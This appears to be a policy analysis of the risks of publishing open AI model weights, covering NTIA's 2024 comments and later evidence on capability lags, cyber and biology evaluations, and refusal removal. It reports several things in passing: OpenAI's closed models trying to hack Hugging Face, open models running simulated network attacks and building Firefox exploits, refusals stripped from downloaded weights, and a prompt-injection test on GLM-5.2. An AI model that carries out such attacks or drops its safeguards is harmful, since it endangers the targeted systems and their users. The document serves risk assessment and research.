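Three research organisations that work on national security also commented. CNAS came closest to recommending that developers withhold weights, RAND favoured controlled access as an alternative to release, and CSET mostly identified questions that needed more research. The descriptions of RAND's and CSET's positions are based on the passages NTIA quotes.

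Withers questioned the comparison with open-source software. When a company publishes ordinary code, more people can find and fix its flaws, which makes its users safer. But the main danger of a powerful AI model may be a user who wants to do harm with it, and publishing the weights helps that user too. People can also read code, while weights are an enormous collection of numbers that even experts struggle to interpret, so researchers usually can't find a specific fault and repair it.

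Withers was also concerned that a government with its own private collection of hacking data could fine-tune an open model on it. Public data included little of the material most relevant to advanced hacking, which was partly why models were not yet good at it. He wanted US officials to check regularly whether adversaries had such material. Before release, a developer would find it hard to test what a model could do after this fine-tuning, because the developer doesn't have the data either.

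Open weights could also weaken American export controls on chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to slow the training of powerful models, but a Chinese lab can avoid that training by downloading an American model. Withers noted, however, that Chinese labs had also copied the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to build similar ones. Withholding the weights does not prevent such copying if the developer still publishes its methods.

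As a compromise, Withers suggested that while the United States was ahead, it could encourage the release of models about as good as China's, or slightly better, and discourage the release of its most advanced ones. Foreign companies might then depend on American models without having access to the best ones. Chinese open models are now only months behind the frontier, so the same rule would let American developers publish very capable models. The rule makes sense as a way to compete with China, but it doesn't ensure that the models are safe.

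OpenAI gave an example of how a developer that publishes weights gives up the ability to cut off users. Together with Microsoft, it had found state-backed hackers using its models and ended their access, which it could not have done if they had been running the models on their own machines. NTIA noted that the hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available.

### Foreign developers and outside researchers

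The main objection to all of these proposals was that an American restriction might not work and would do damage even if it failed. The Center for Data Innovation told NTIA that restrictions would fail to address the risk while slowing innovation and making the United States less competitive. NTIA accepted much of this. If other countries allowed developers to publish equally dangerous weights, the risk would remain, and investment and talent might move there. Restrictions could also make it harder for outsiders to examine models and improve their safety.

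RAND favoured coordination on foreign developers and advised anyone planning controls to consider which foreign actors could build equally capable models. The Johns Hopkins centre wanted officials to check whether comparable models would be available from sources beyond American control. It suggested working through the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. China is not a member, and the centre noted that the group's software controls exempt anything "in the public domain", so members might have to change the rules to cover published weights.

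MIRI gave NTIA no plan for foreign developers. It also expected cheaper hardware and better algorithms to let more and more groups train models as good as the leading closed ones. If so, an American rule could delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably not prevent it. The delay could still help if governments or defenders used the time well.

These commenters had a better answer on outside research. MIRI acknowledged that withholding weights would hinder it and proposed that the government help researchers study the internals of powerful models without receiving a copy of the weights, for example through the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing and other tools. The Johns Hopkins centre also thought that safety experts could test closed models if companies gave them access. RAND acknowledged that publishing weights helps people find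 biases and vulnerabilities, but it also pointed to controlled access, usually through a programming interface.

A controlled service suits a rich company better than a university. In a passage that NTIA quotes, CSET pointed out that academic labs build most biological design models and usually share them openly. Many of those researchers lack the time, money and infrastructure to run a controlled service. The people who would have to withhold the biological models that most worried the Johns Hopkins centre may therefore be among the least able to offer such a service instead.

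## Where the two sides part, and the evidence since 2024

Most commenters accepted marginal risk as the right measure, and few disputed that nobody can recall published weights, but they still gave NTIA opposite advice. They disagreed about what to compare a release with, how much warning closed models give, how likely misuse is, and whether any safeguard can survive once other people control the weights.

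### What to compare a release with

NTIA defined marginal risk more strictly than most commenters had. It counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models that fall outside the definition in Biden's order.
3. It comes from models that developers have not yet released, over and above those that people can already download.

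NTIA applied the condition about future models only to policies that would restrict weights, since such policies do little about files people already have. But under this condition, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each new open model is slightly more useful to an attacker than the last. No single release adds enough to look dangerous by this test, yet after ten releases the attacker is far better off. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another one, but it didn't explain how to add up a series of small increases in risk.

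Taken literally, the comparison with smaller models also leaves out sexual images made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is far below the order's size threshold, even though abusive imagery was the harm with the best evidence.

NTIA admitted that evidence may arrive only after a model is released. This is a problem for anyone who wants proof before restrictions, because the proof may come from the release itself. It is less of a problem for MIRI, which wanted the developer to show that a model was safe.

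Since then, some Chinese companies have left a short gap between launching a model and releasing its weights, which allows time for testing before the release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July. Moonshot did the same with its next model, which launched on 23 October with the weights due by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

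Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying weights for safety, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Both companies' releases were short versions of the staged release that Anthony Barrett proposed to NTIA, but the companies acted voluntarily, and all three models are now open.

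No experiment can settle who should carry the burden of proof, because that depends on how much worse an irreversible mistake is than a needless restriction. But a good test could narrow the dispute. Testers would compare how well people do at a dangerous task using each of three tools: the open model with its refusals removed, the best closed model with its safeguards on, and a search engine. If they finished before the weights were released, the test would provide the evidence the Stanford and Princeton researchers want, early enough to satisfy MIRI.

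### How much warning closed models give

NTIA wanted to use closed models as an early warning, so it needed to know how far open models lagged behind them. Commenters gave different answers in 2024. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, which uses AI in clinical trials, said six to 12 months. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, thought it had fallen from 28 months to eight or ten. EleutherAI considered it unpredictable, and CSET suggested asking the developers.

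Several groups have since measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an overall score that is comparable over time. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights came out. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released a week before NTIA published its report, was only 71 days behind. By this measure, every numerical estimate of the lag that commenters gave for 2024 was too long.

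The lag hasn't shrunk steadily since then, and EleutherAI's answer has held up rather well. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it grows between releases. A month after K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it had reached 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

Other groups measured different things. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes two averages for overall ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an estimate based on how long a task models can complete.

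| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | 93 days |

These numbers don't form a trend, since each group used its own tests and the measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

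CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the model scored 75%, compared with 87% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, the scores were 42% and 61%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI rated it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

Even within cybersecurity, how far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short exercises but was nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. It had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that this didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

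According to Mozilla's figures, open models are improving faster than closed ones. The length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long, so if both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is fragile, and Mozilla campaigns for open models, but people can check the prediction.

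The leading open models are now Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. This makes CSET's suggestion harder to follow, because the developers American officials would most need to ask are in China.

The most useful measurement for NTIA would cover one dangerous ability at a time, use tests that no developer has seen, and measure the lag from when officials learned of the ability. Raschka points out that labs may reach a score privately before they release a model. If they told the government then, it would have more warning than these figures suggest. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and whether a few months is enough depends on what they can do in that time.

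### What people have done with open models, and what they could do

The 2024 comments contained little direct evidence about biological weapons. The *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's report repeatedly cites a red-team study that RAND published in January 2024. Small teams playing attackers spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were.

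The study was reasonable evidence about the chatbots of 2023, but it covered planning, not laboratory work, and a small study can easily miss a modest effect. NTIA's finding that no current model offered any uplift went further than this evidence supported, though an endnote gave AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a possible counterexample.

Official tests of newer open models have been narrower. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the result shows how readily the model answers but doesn't measure uplift. A better test would be a large trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work that needs the same skills as dangerous work, with and without help from an open model whose refusals have been removed.

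The evidence on cybersecurity has changed much more. Kapoor and colleagues based their reassuring assessment partly on the fact that two chatbots both spotted a bug in one piece of code. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in 10% of attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

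The simulation was easier than a real attack because the testers gave the models initial access to a network with no active defenders and a deliberate path through it. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. It did worse at turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. It never managed to run code of its choice in the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

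By October, researchers at Epoch AI had found, more worryingly, that GLM-5.3 could turn Mozilla's security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. These fixes can become public before users receive the update. The model produced attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the victim would only have to click once. Kapoor and colleagues had expected defenders to benefit more than attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems, but in this case the defenders' fixes gave attackers a starting point.

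Price also affects the added risk. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

All of these measure ability, and there is much less evidence of actual harm. NTIA gave one early example in which Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login credentials. In the clearest recent incident, OpenAI's closed models tried to hack into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off. That supports the argument that openness helps defenders, though one incident can't show how often it does.

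*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, written by researchers for Harvard's Belfer Center, still treats the first such attack as a future event and makes nine falsifiable predictions about it.

The harm from abusive imagery that Thorn reported to NTIA came before any measurements, and nobody needed a benchmark to establish that open models could produce such imagery.

Better incident records would help show how much misuse open models cause, but a simple count would be biased. The developer of a closed model can report the misuse it catches, while investigators would have to identify an open model from seized machines or traces of the attack. A low count for open models could mean either that criminals rarely use them or that nobody notices when they do.

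### Whether safeguards can last

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. In 2024 NTIA thought weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release might be a better safeguard, but it said there was limited technical understanding of how well this worked.

In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested a more thorough approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had failed at least ten times sooner. The researchers detected no loss in unrelated abilities from the filtering.

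This is the best evidence against the view that nothing a developer does can survive release. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a developer can leave out specialist text more easily than the programming skills that hackers and ordinary engineers share.

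Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it deliberately made a more dangerous version that didn't refuse requests, could browse the web and had extra training in biology. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, that version scored 25.7%, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model and 32.2% for OpenAI's closed model o3 with browsing and without refusals. Three Chinese open models scored between 16.7% and 18.4% without browsing. OpenAI's models remained far below human experts at such work, and the company published the weights.

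This came close to the test MIRI had asked for in 2024, since OpenAI tried to draw out its model's most harmful capabilities before release. It also included the comparison with existing models that the Stanford and Princeton researchers wanted. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the result holds only for the tools and training methods it tried.

Tests in 2026 found weaker protection in the leading Chinese models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests from CAISI, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated purpose. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got no refusals on its cyberattack and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai then added screening of risky requests, monitoring and more refusal training to GLM-5.3. The screening and monitoring can protect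 Z.ai's own service, but people who download the weights can run the model without these two safeguards.

Some safeguards do last, because the user wants them. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents, and none of the publicly known attacks worked. A company that runs the model has good reason to keep that protection. NTIA similarly wrote in 2024 that harms the model's operator wants to avoid are easier to prevent than deliberate ones.

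To find out whether filtering is enough, researchers would have to repeat the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on a model as large as today's leading ones, then pay an outside team with search tools to restore the missing knowledge. If restoring it cost nearly as much as training a comparable model from scratch, publishing the weights would give attackers little, but MIRI's objection to releasing such models would stand if the work cost a few thousand dollars.
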